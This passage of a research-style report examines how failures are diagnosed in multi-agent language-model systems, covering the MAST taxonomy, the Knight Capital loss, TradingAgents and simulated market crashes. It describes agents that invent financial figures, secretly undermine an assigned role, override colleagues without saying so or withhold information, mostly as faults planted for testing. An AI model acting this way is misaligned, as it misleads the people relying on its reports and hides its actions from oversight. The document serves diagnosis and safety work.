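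In and colleagues argue that models have looked worse than they are because tests accept only one answer. They asked models to rank suspicious steps and compared the rankings with their three experts' rankings. On hand-designed systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for random ranking and 1 for a perfect match. Combining three models from different families raised the score to about 0.50. These results are good evidence that models can produce a useful list of suspect steps. But experts agree fairly well when they follow a fixed rule, so ambiguity alone probably doesn't explain why models find the exact step only a third of the time.

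### Reading, replay and causal methods

Having a model read the trace is the simplest method and needs no working copy of the system, but the model can give a convincing explanation for the wrong step. Asking several investigators separately may help. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) found that a system's own agents, assessing a failure independently and then voting, beat a single model reading the trace.

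Replay is the only one of these methods that tests whether a step affected the outcome. It needs a system that can restart from any step, and it can take a lot of computation if each test requires 20 reruns. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, it raised the share of correct answers only from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about six more among the 220 failures. One likely reason the gain was small is that a model first read the trace and chose which steps to replay, so replay could rule out a wrongly chosen step but couldn't easily find one that the model had overlooked.

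Causal methods are meant to narrow the search by working out which steps depended on which. Jin and colleagues describe one, called CHIEF, that uses a language model to turn the log into a causal graph and then works back through it from the failure. In the fund's failed run, such a graph could rule out the wrong date as the cause, because no arrow would lead from it to the purchase. But the graph is the language model's interpretation of the log, and a missing arrow could hide the real cause. The fund can make its graph more reliable by having software record which output each agent received.

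*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, lists another approach, spectrum analysis. In ordinary software, it compares the parts of a program that run in failed tests with those that run in successful ones. If the filings agent used last year's column in nine of ten failed studies and one of ten successful ones, the comparison would flag the use of that column as a likely cause. But it would also flag anything that tended to accompany the error, such as an unusual page layout. The comparison shows only an association, so establishing the cause would still require replay.

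The fund could sensibly have two or three different models suggest possible causes, use the recorded dependencies to rule some out, and test the rest by replay. A person should make the final decision when a failure is expensive.

### The 14 failure modes of MAST

Once the fund has diagnosed many failures, it can look for patterns, which requires consistent names for what went wrong. The best-known set of names is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) published in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*

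Six experts studied 150 traces from five frameworks for building multi-agent systems. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines and covered programming and mathematics. The experts named the problems they saw, without a preset list of categories, until further traces contained no new ones. Three of them then independently labelled five traces at a time, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. After three rounds they had 14 failure modes and an agreement score of 0.88. That score is high, but it comes from only 15 traces, labelled by people who had just settled the definitions together.

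The researchers then gave OpenAI's o1 model the label definitions and some examples. Its agreement with the experts was 0.77, compared with 0.58 without the examples. It found 77% of the labels the experts had assigned, and about 17% of the labels it assigned were ones they hadn't. The researchers used it to label 1,642 traces from seven frameworks.

The table gives all 14 modes, with invented examples from the fund.

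| Failure mode | Share of labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **System design** | **44.2%** | |
| Disobeys the task specification | 11.8% | The filings agent uses the annual report when the brief asks for the half-year report |
| Disobeys its role | 1.5% | The news agent proposes a trade |
| Repeats a step | 15.7% | The filings agent reads the same report five times |
| Loses the conversation history | 2.8% | The orchestrator asks for a report it already has |
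| Doesn't know when to stop | 12.4% | Research continues after every output is complete |
| **Misalignment between agents** | **32.4%** | |
| Restarts the conversation | 2.2% | Two agents begin a settled discussion again |
| Doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8% | An agent guesses which year the brief means |
| Drifts from the task | 7.4% | A study of Arden's debts turns into a history of toolmaking |
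| Withholds information | 0.85% | The filings agent leaves out a change of auditor |
| Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | A portfolio agent values Arden without the debt table it received |
| Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% | The risk agent concludes that a trade breaks a limit, then approves it |
| **Verification** | **23.5%** | |
| Stops too early | 6.2% | The orchestrator reports before the filings agent has finished |
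| Checks nothing, or too little | 8.2% | The verifier checks the totals but not the dates |
| Checks incorrectly | 9.1% | The verifier approves a figure from the wrong column |

The table's percentages are shares of all the labels, so they add up to 100% even though one run can have several labels. Repeated steps make up 15.7% of the labels, but they can occur in a much larger share of runs. When the ChatDev framework ran on the small model CodeLlama-7B, the annotator found repeated steps in 97 of 100 runs.

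Runs with many labels also affect the shares more. The 200 CodeLlama runs averaged about seven labels each, against about 2.5 for the 200 runs on a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The fund can use the table as a list of things to look for, but its own shares could be very different.

Most of the labels describe symptoms. An agent might repeat a step because it has lost its history, because its instructions don't say when to stop, or because a tool keeps failing, and each cause needs a different repair. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that missing information can also have several causes. The labels also don't identify the step that made a run fail, and some of them often appear in successful runs.

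The data also cover only models from early 2025 or earlier, and most of the frameworks have agents take turns. As a result, none of the 14 modes describes two agents spending the same cash at the same time. The filings agent's misread column has no obvious label either, because the researchers concentrated on failures that better system design could reduce.

### Two changes to ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues also tested whether diagnosing failures helps repair them. ChatDev imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive and programmer. In some runs, the agent in charge of the product ended discussions before the chief executive agent had agreed. The researchers rewrote the roles so that only the senior agent could end a discussion. In a second experiment, they changed the workflow so that work could go back for revision until the chief technology agent confirmed the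 work had passed every review.

| Version of ChatDev | Programs completed correctly | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 of 32 | 25.0% |
| Clearer roles | 11 of 32 | 34.4% |
| Repeated review | 13 of 32 | 40.6% |

(The counts are calculated from the published percentages.)

The reported improvements of 9.4% and 15.6% are percentage points. In relative terms, success rose by 38% and 63%, but this amounts to only three and five more programs. With 32 tasks, the larger gain has a margin of error of about 23 points either way, so it could be due to chance. On HumanEval, a standard programming test, the same changes raised the score from 89.6% to 90.3% and 91.5%.

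A second case study has stronger evidence because the researchers repeated it six times on 200 mathematics problems. With GPT-4, a clearer prompt that included a checking step raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%. Dividing the work among a solver, a programmer and a verifier raised it to only 85.5%, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement. With GPT-4o, the clearer prompt and the division of work each raised accuracy to about 89%.

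### Whether better models will be enough

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models will not be enough to remove all these failures, because many come from how the system is organised. Their data allow a partial test, because they ran two models of very different strength in ChatDev and also ran the stronger one in another framework, MetaGPT. The table shows how many of 100 runs had each label.

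| Failure mode | ChatDev, CodeLlama-7B | ChatDev, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | MetaGPT, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifts from the task | 76 | 9 | 0 |
| Acts against its own reasoning | 93 | 20 | 16 |
| Repeats a step | 97 | 96 | 35 |
| Doesn't know when to stop | 97 | 94 | 3 |
| Stops too early | 25 | 1 | 47 |

The stronger model drifted far less often and usually acted in line with its own reasoning, but it repeated steps and failed to stop about as often as the weaker one. Moving the stronger model to MetaGPT nearly eliminated the failure to stop, although the agents then often stopped too early. These results support the conjecture for these two frameworks, but they don't show that design matters more than the model in general. The share of failures in each category of the taxonomy can't show that either, because the taxonomy concentrates on failures that design can reduce.

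Later evidence is mixed. Working in pairs lowered performance far less for strong models than for weak ones on Sun and colleagues' puzzles, so better models reduce some coordination failures. Yet even strong models did much worse in pairs than alone on Khatua and colleagues' programming tasks. Every model that Ma and colleagues tested sometimes exceeded the shared payment cap, but the one model they retested after the controls changed stayed within it.

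A better model can also make the team unnecessary, as Kimi K3 may have done on BrowseComp. Using a single agent avoids coordination failures, but it helps only if that agent can do the whole task in the time available.

The claim that better models alone won't be enough has therefore held up so far, at least for tasks that still need several agents. The most direct test would be to rerun the MAST frameworks on the strongest models of 2026, but none of these later studies did so.

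## Failures in automated trading and investment systems

Automated trading systems caused large losses long before language models could place orders. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Its programs contained no language model, but they ran in parallel, and their failure is unusually well documented.

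### Knight Capital in 2012

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, investigated the loss. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes a program called SMARS, which split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. In the days before 1 August, Knight updated SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, but a technician failed to install the new code on one of its eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

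The missed server still contained Power Peg, a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so that setting started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the server sent orders for 100 at a time, Power Peg should have stopped after ten trades, but it would send an eleventh order and keep going. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this information to SMARS.

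The faulty code turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost an average of more than $10 million a minute.

Knight had several chances to catch the error.

- **E-mails.** Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 messages that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
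- **A position limit.** The unwanted shares collected in an account with a limit of $2 million, but nothing connected that limit to the software that sent orders. At the average rate at which the positions grew, they would have passed $2 million in about a second.
- **A monitoring screen.** Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened. The screen didn't show the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

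Knight's engineers then looked for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Incoming orders then started Power Peg on those servers too.

A smaller accident had already exposed the weakness. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks used leftover test data from a weekend exercise to set its Monday morning prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

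### What carries over to language-model agents

The invented fund could easily repeat Knight's version error. Suppose it decides to count leases as debt but updates the brief of only one of its two portfolio agents. The two agents would value the same company differently, and neither brief would contain a sign of the error. Before trading starts, software should confirm that every agent has the expected model, brief and tools. It should also remove tools that the fund no longer uses, because an agent may call any tool that remains available.

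After a lost confirmation or a restart, an execution agent may also lack an accurate record of how much of an order the broker has filled. The software should subtract the broker's confirmed trades from the approved amount and block any trading beyond the remainder.

The fund also needs a rule that, in an emergency, it stops trading first and looks for the cause afterwards. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its engineers no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Restoring an earlier version may not be safe, since that version may have its own faults.

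Other features of the case don't apply to AI agents. Knight's fault was repeatable, so a single test order sent to the eighth server with the new setting would probably have exposed it, but a filings agent might read a debt correctly 19 times and misread it the twentieth. Comparing the files on the eight servers would also have revealed the missing update, but two agents with identical files can still behave differently.

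Language-model agents are also much slower. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, found that TradingAgents, a popular multi-agent trading system, took more than 240 seconds per decision. At that speed it would make about 11 decisions in 45 minutes, whereas Knight's servers completed 4 million trades in that time. Slowness gives only partial protection, because one decision by an agent can start an ordinary program that trades very fast.

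Knight's eight servers all had the same job, so the case has little bearing on whether to divide research among specialists. It is, however, good evidence about inconsistent versions, missing feedback and disconnected limits.

### Checks before an order reaches the market

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of accident in 2010. As the SEC described it in 2013, the market access rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block three kinds of order:

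- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders that exceed set limits on price or size, either individually or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

Brokers must also keep a written description of these controls and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC (2013), the case was its first enforcement action under the rule.

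Where a check is placed matters as much as what it checks. Knight had controls at the points where customers' orders entered its systems, and the 212 orders were ordinary. The error arose later, inside SMARS, where no control compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. The fund's risk agent can miss errors in the same way if it approves a trade before the execution agent writes the order. The last check should therefore come after the execution agent, in ordinary software that reads the final order.

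Pre-trade checks would stop some of the fund's earlier failures but not others.

| Failure | Would a pre-trade check stop it? |
|---|---|
| The execution agent reads "$70,000" as 70,000 shares | Yes, if the size limit is below $7 million |
| The execution agent repeats an order after a lost confirmation | Yes, if both orders have the same identifier |
| Two portfolio agents each buy $7 million of one company's shares | Only if the check adds up the whole fund's purchases |
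| A portfolio agent buys $5 million of Arden Tools because of a misread debt | No, because the order's size and price are normal |

The total must include orders that the broker hasn't filled yet. Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but it didn't count such orders toward them. Suppose the fund owns $6 million of Arden shares, has open orders for another $3 million and wants to buy $2 million more. A check that adds only the new purchase to current holdings would give a total of $8 million, within the fund's $10 million limit. But if every order is filled, the fund will own $11 million.

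A fund needs its own controls even when its broker has some. The broker sets its limits mainly to protect itself and the market, and it may let a customer put far more than 10% of its money into one company.

### One system or many owners

The *flash crash* of May 2010 involved programs and traders from many firms, whereas Knight owned every program involved in its accident and could have switched them all off. According to Wang and Saxena, the market fell by about 9%, briefly erasing nearly $1 trillion, and the fall reversed within the hour. A large programme of sales was part of the crash, and as prices swung more widely, each further sale moved the price more.

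Nobody had divided a task among those firms, so the crash was not a failure of division in the sense used for the fund's agents. The firms' programs shared no orchestrator or objective, and they affected one another mainly through prices. If the fund's two portfolio agents both plan to sell bank shares, the orchestrator can compare their plans and reduce the total, but the fund and a rival firm cannot see each other's plans. The protections available between firms are the exchange's trading pauses and whatever limits each firm sets for itself.

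A failure inside one firm can still affect the wider market. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading during the 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

### TradingAgents

TradingAgents is an open-source system that imitates the staff of a trading firm. Wang and Saxena call it the most widely used academic design of its kind, with more than 100,000 stars (a rough measure of popularity) on the code-sharing site GitHub by October 2026. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues describe its twelve agents as forming four layers.

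| Layer | Agents | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Market, fundamentals, news and social media analysts | Report on prices, company accounts, news and public mood |
| Research | Bull researcher, bear researcher, research manager | Argue for and against investing, then weigh the arguments |
| Risk | Risky, safe and neutral analysts | Argue for more, less or moderate exposure |
| Decision | Risk manager, trader | Settle the disagreement and produce the trading decision |

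The agents send each other data in structured reports and debate in ordinary language. A bull researcher makes the best case for a share and a bear researcher makes the best case against it. Their debate is meant to expose weak arguments on both sides.

Agents in the later layers work largely from the analysts' reports, so the debate between the bull and bear agents does little to stop an analyst's error from spreading. If the fundamentals analyst invents a profit figure, the bull can cite it as a reason to buy and the bear can argue that the share price already reflects it, without either checking the company's accounts.

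### Planted faults in TradingAgents

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues planted six faults in TradingAgents to test POIROT, their method for finding the agent responsible for a failure. Each run had one fault, and they ran each fault 17 times with each of three language models, for 102 runs per model.

- The market analyst described a clearly rising share as a falling one.
- The fundamentals analyst invented revenues, margins and earnings.
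- The news analyst invented a major corporate scandal.
- The bull researcher claimed to argue for the investment while undermining it.
- The safe analyst argued for the largest possible position.
- The risk manager overrode the risk analysts' agreement to reduce risk, without mentioning that it had done so.

In the version of POIROT that worked best, each of the twelve agents first reviews the run privately, then votes on which of 15 components caused the failure. The components are the twelve agents, the system's memory, its workflow and its data feeds. A program counts the votes. For comparison, a single model that hadn't taken part in the run read the whole log and gave its own answer.

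The table shows how many of the 17 runs each approach got right. DS is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and 120B and 20B are two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS.

| Faulty agent | Single model: DS | 120B | 20B | Private votes: DS | 120B | 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market analyst | 11 | 0 | 2 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Fundamentals analyst | 16 | 17 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| News analyst | 16 | 0 | 8 | 17 | 13 | 17 |
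| Bull researcher | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Safe analyst | 8 | 0 | 1 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Risk manager | 2 | 17 | 14 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| **All 102 runs** | **55** | **34** | **41** | **87** | **85** | **68** |

(The counts for private votes are calculated from published percentages.)

The single model's perfect scores with GPT-OSS 120B are misleading. It blamed the fundamentals analyst in every run except those in which the risk manager was at fault, so it was bound to be right when the fundamentals analyst was at fault.

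Almost nobody noticed that the bull researcher, the agent assigned to argue for the investment, was failing in its role. Its reports acknowledged the company's strengths and then stressed the risks, as a careful analyst might. An investigator can check an invented profit against the accounts, but has no similar record of how enthusiastic a bull should be. Such a role therefore needs a checkable output, for example three reasons to buy, each with a source.

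Letting the agents share their views made them much worse at finding the fault.

| How the investigation works | DS | 120B | 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single model reads the whole log | 54% | 33% | 40% |
| The agents vote after reading their part of the log | 83% | 67% | 37% |
| The agents also review the run privately before voting | 85% | 83% | 67% |
| The agents read one another's reviews before voting | 36% | 34% | 54% |
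| The agents then also question one another before voting | 67% | 48% | 50% |

Most of the reviews mentioned an oddity in the company data that was unrelated to the planted fault. Unlike the debating agents that gave up a correct answer, many agents still named the faulty agent after reading the reviews, but they added the fundamentals analyst or the market analyst to their vote. The added analyst received at least as many votes as the faulty agent and often won.

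The comparison with the single model somewhat favours the agents. The program that counts their votes always names exactly one component, and exactly one was faulty in every run. The single model didn't know how many were faulty, and its answer was marked wrong if it named an innocent agent along with the culprit. With DeepSeek, only 35% of the agents' private votes named the culprit and nothing else, yet the count was right in 85% of runs, so much of the agents' accuracy came from the counting rule.

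Both approaches also started from the knowledge that something had gone wrong, so the tests don't show how often either would blame an agent after a run without a fault. Private voting used 14 to 23 times as many tokens as the single model, which might be acceptable after a large loss but not after every trade. The tests measured whether an investigator could find the fault, not how much money the fault would have cost.

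### Faults nobody planted

The sessions also contained two unplanned faults. The data feed supplied company results for quarters that ended *after* the date the system was supposed to be trading on. Two analysts also reported indicator values without calling the tools that retrieve them, so the numbers had no visible source.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues left both faults in because real systems have such problems, and they call the future results "harmless". That is reasonable for their test, in which the planted fault was the intended answer. Leaving future results in a test of profits would be a serious mistake, because an agent that reads next quarter's earnings can look like a skilled investor.

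The future results also complicate the scoring. DeepSeek, as the single model, blamed the fundamentals analyst in 42 of the 85 runs in which another agent had the planted fault. The researchers think the future results may explain this. If so, some answers they counted as wrong had pointed towards a real fault, although it lay more with the data feed than with the analyst.

An ordinary program could have caught both problems without any voting, by rejecting every record published after the simulated date and every indicator with no matching tool result in the trace. Those two checks would cost the fund less than asking twelve agents what went wrong, and would be more reliable.

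### A review of 15 trading designs

Wang and Saxena asked whether published trading agents have the controls they would need in a crash. They began with 127 papers, read 40 in full and rated 15 single-agent and multi-agent designs, including TradingAgents. Two reviewers gave each design full, partial or no credit on four questions about robustness, and no design received full credit on any of them.

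| Question | Partial credit | No credit |
|---|---|---|
| Does it look for signs of a coming crash? | 5 | 10 |
| Can it react quickly to a shock? | 3 | 12 |
| Does it contain losses? | 6 | 9 |
| Can it recover after a crash? | 7 | 8 |

TradingAgents is one of three designs that received partial credit on all four criteria. Its risk team can override a dangerous trade, but only through messages and debate, and no fixed rule requires it to act.

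The most important gaps are in controls outside the language model. None of the 15 papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for a model to respond. Of the seven designs with published code, none enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. In TradingAgents, the model writes a "stop-loss" (a price at which the system should sell to limit its losses) in its report, but nothing in the code acts on it.

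The papers and the code don't always match. The QuantAgent paper describes a stop-loss and an agent that monitors risk, but the released code has neither. FinMem's code includes a feature that should make it more cautious, but the released program never switches it on. A fund that adopts a published design should therefore read the code as well as the paper.

The ratings are based on what each paper describes, and Wang and Saxena state that a poor rating doesn't prove that a running system lacks the control. None of the seven code releases can send an order to a broker, so their lack of software to block one isn't surprising. The danger arises when somebody connects such a prototype to a real account and assumes that its "risk manager" will enforce limits.

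The code audit relied mainly on a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which read the files without running the systems. Its three readings agreed on 56 of 63 ratings, and the researchers settled the disagreements by checking the code. When they also had a language model rate the papers, it disagreed with the human reviewers on 53% of the judgements. The general finding that outside controls are missing seems solid, but small differences between designs' ratings deserve little weight.

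### Hundreds of agents in a simulated market

To estimate how much the lack of these controls could cost, Wang and Saxena first measured how three models respond to falling prices. They told each model that it held 300 shares, gave it the recent price, and asked whether to buy, sell or hold. When the price had fallen 6% in five minutes and the holding was already losing money, DeepSeek V4 Flash chose to sell in eight of nine answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash often bought after a fall if it had only just acquired the shares. GPT-5.6 Luna never traded on price changes alone.

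They then built a simulated market in one share with a true value of $100 and filled it with agents that behaved like these models. Each agent made a decision every 240 seconds, the time the researchers had measured for TradingAgents. Other traders bought when the price fell below $100 and sold when it rose above $100. The researchers ran each situation 50 times, with a moderate sale by an outside seller and with a larger one that imitated the crash of 2010. The table shows the deepest fall in each run, averaged across runs.

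| Agents in the market | Moderate sale | Large sale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 GPT-5.6 Luna agents | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 Gemini agents | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents, with an automatic halt | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents, each stopped after a 3% loss | 3.3% | 9.2% |

The automatic halt freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without consulting a model. It eliminated the agents' effect in both situations. It can also trigger when nothing is wrong, and with 400 DeepSeek agents it did so an average of 0.6 times per calm hour.

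A loss limit helped when it stopped an agent from trading after a 3% loss. When it sold the agent's shares at that point instead, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each forced sale lowered the price, which pushed other agents past their own limits and made them sell too. This second kind of limit, called a stop-loss, can make sense for one small investor but be dangerous when hundreds use the same one.

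Faster agents made the large crash worse. When the DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds, the price fell by 35.9%, because more of them sold before it could recover.

The exact numbers are uncertain because the agents' behaviour in each market condition came from only nine answers. With 300 DeepSeek agents, the moderate sale led to a fall of at least 5% in 94% of runs, but that share ranged from 40% to 100% when the researchers redrew the nine answers at random. The market was also about as easy to move as that for a thinly traded share, so the same number of agents would move a large company's price much less.

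The simulated agents each managed a separate investor's shares, exchanged no messages and had no specialised roles. The experiment is therefore evidence about market-wide common-cause failure among investors who use similar models, not about the division of work inside one fund. Every agent in the experiment also had the halt. If only one fund installed it, the halt would keep that fund's agents from joining a sell-off but couldn't stop other investors' agents.

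### How backtests hide failures

Developers usually judge a trading system with a *backtest*, which replays past market data and calculates what the system's decisions would have earned. Even a backtest run honestly can miss most of the failures described so far.

When trading agents are tested on historical data, information from the future can leak in. The data feed in TradingAgents supplied results from later quarters, but some leaks are harder to notice. Suppose Arden Tools published its figures for the quarter to 30 June on 10 August. If the database files them under 30 June, the agents can trade on them 41 days too early. The database should record when each figure became public and give the agents only what an investor could have read at the time.

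Language models add a second leak, because their training data may cover the test period. Wang and Saxena replayed a false news report about President Obama that had moved the market in 2013. Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in only 28% of its decisions, and most of its other responses named the 2013 incident or called the report a hoax. When the researchers replaced the name with "the President", it sold in 96%. A backtest with the original wording would have made the model's judgement look good, when it was apparently drawing on training data about the incident. Removing names helps a little, but it is safer to test only on events after the model's training data ends, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov did with their forecasting questions.

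A backtest that leaves out trading costs can hide a coordination failure. Suppose a fund has two portfolio agents, and every trading day one buys $1 million of Arden shares while the other sells the same amount. The fund's holding doesn't change, so a backtest without costs records no loss. If each trade costs 0.1%, the fund pays $2,000 a day, or $500,000 over 250 trading days.

A backtest can also leave out the time that agents need. If it pauses the market while they run, every order goes through at the price the agent read, although a real price could have moved during the four minutes that TradingAgents takes. If it runs the agents one after another, two of them can never spend the same cash at once. Past prices don't respond to new orders, so a backtest can't show 400 agents driving a price down.

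Many backtests cover too short a period to separate skill from luck. Suppose a team of agents earns 4% a year more than a single agent on average, and the difference between their returns has a volatility of 10% a year. Over three months, the team's expected lead is 1%, with a standard deviation of 5%, so the single agent would come out ahead about 42% of the time. The expected lead would exceed the usual margin of error only after about 24 years. A short test will probably also miss rare events. If a severe shock happens once in five years on average, a three-month test has about a 5% chance of including one.

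Profit is a poor way to detect mistakes. The fund's agents misread Arden's debt and paid $100 for shares worth $90. If the whole market then rose and took Arden's shares to $110, the backtest would record a 10% gain and the purchase would look like a good decision. A backtest should therefore count errors in the traces, including figures without a source, opposing trades and broken limits, separately from returns.

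### Evidence from live trading

Language-model agents already trade with real money. Wang and Saxena cite Robinhood, an American brokerage, as reporting more than 150,000 accounts with agentic trading by September 2026. The figure doesn't separate accounts that use several agents from those that use one, and it doesn't measure how much the accounts trade or whether they make money.

None of the cases above is a real loss reliably traced to poor coordination between language-model agents. Knight's loss was real, but ordinary software caused it. Researchers planted the six faults in TradingAgents, and the crashes with hundreds of agents took place in a simulation.

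Such a loss would be hard for outsiders to identify. Suppose the fund loses 4% in a month when the market falls 3%. The extra $1 million could come from two agents working against each other, from a single misread filing or from bad luck. The published return wouldn't show which, and only someone with the fund's traces and the broker's records could find out.

A live trial could produce that evidence. The fund could give $1 million to the team and $1 million to a single agent with the same data, tools and computing budget, and save every trace. It could then count how often the team repeated an order, traded against itself or used an out-of-date balance, and calculate what each error cost. A few months of returns wouldn't settle whether the team or the single agent was better.
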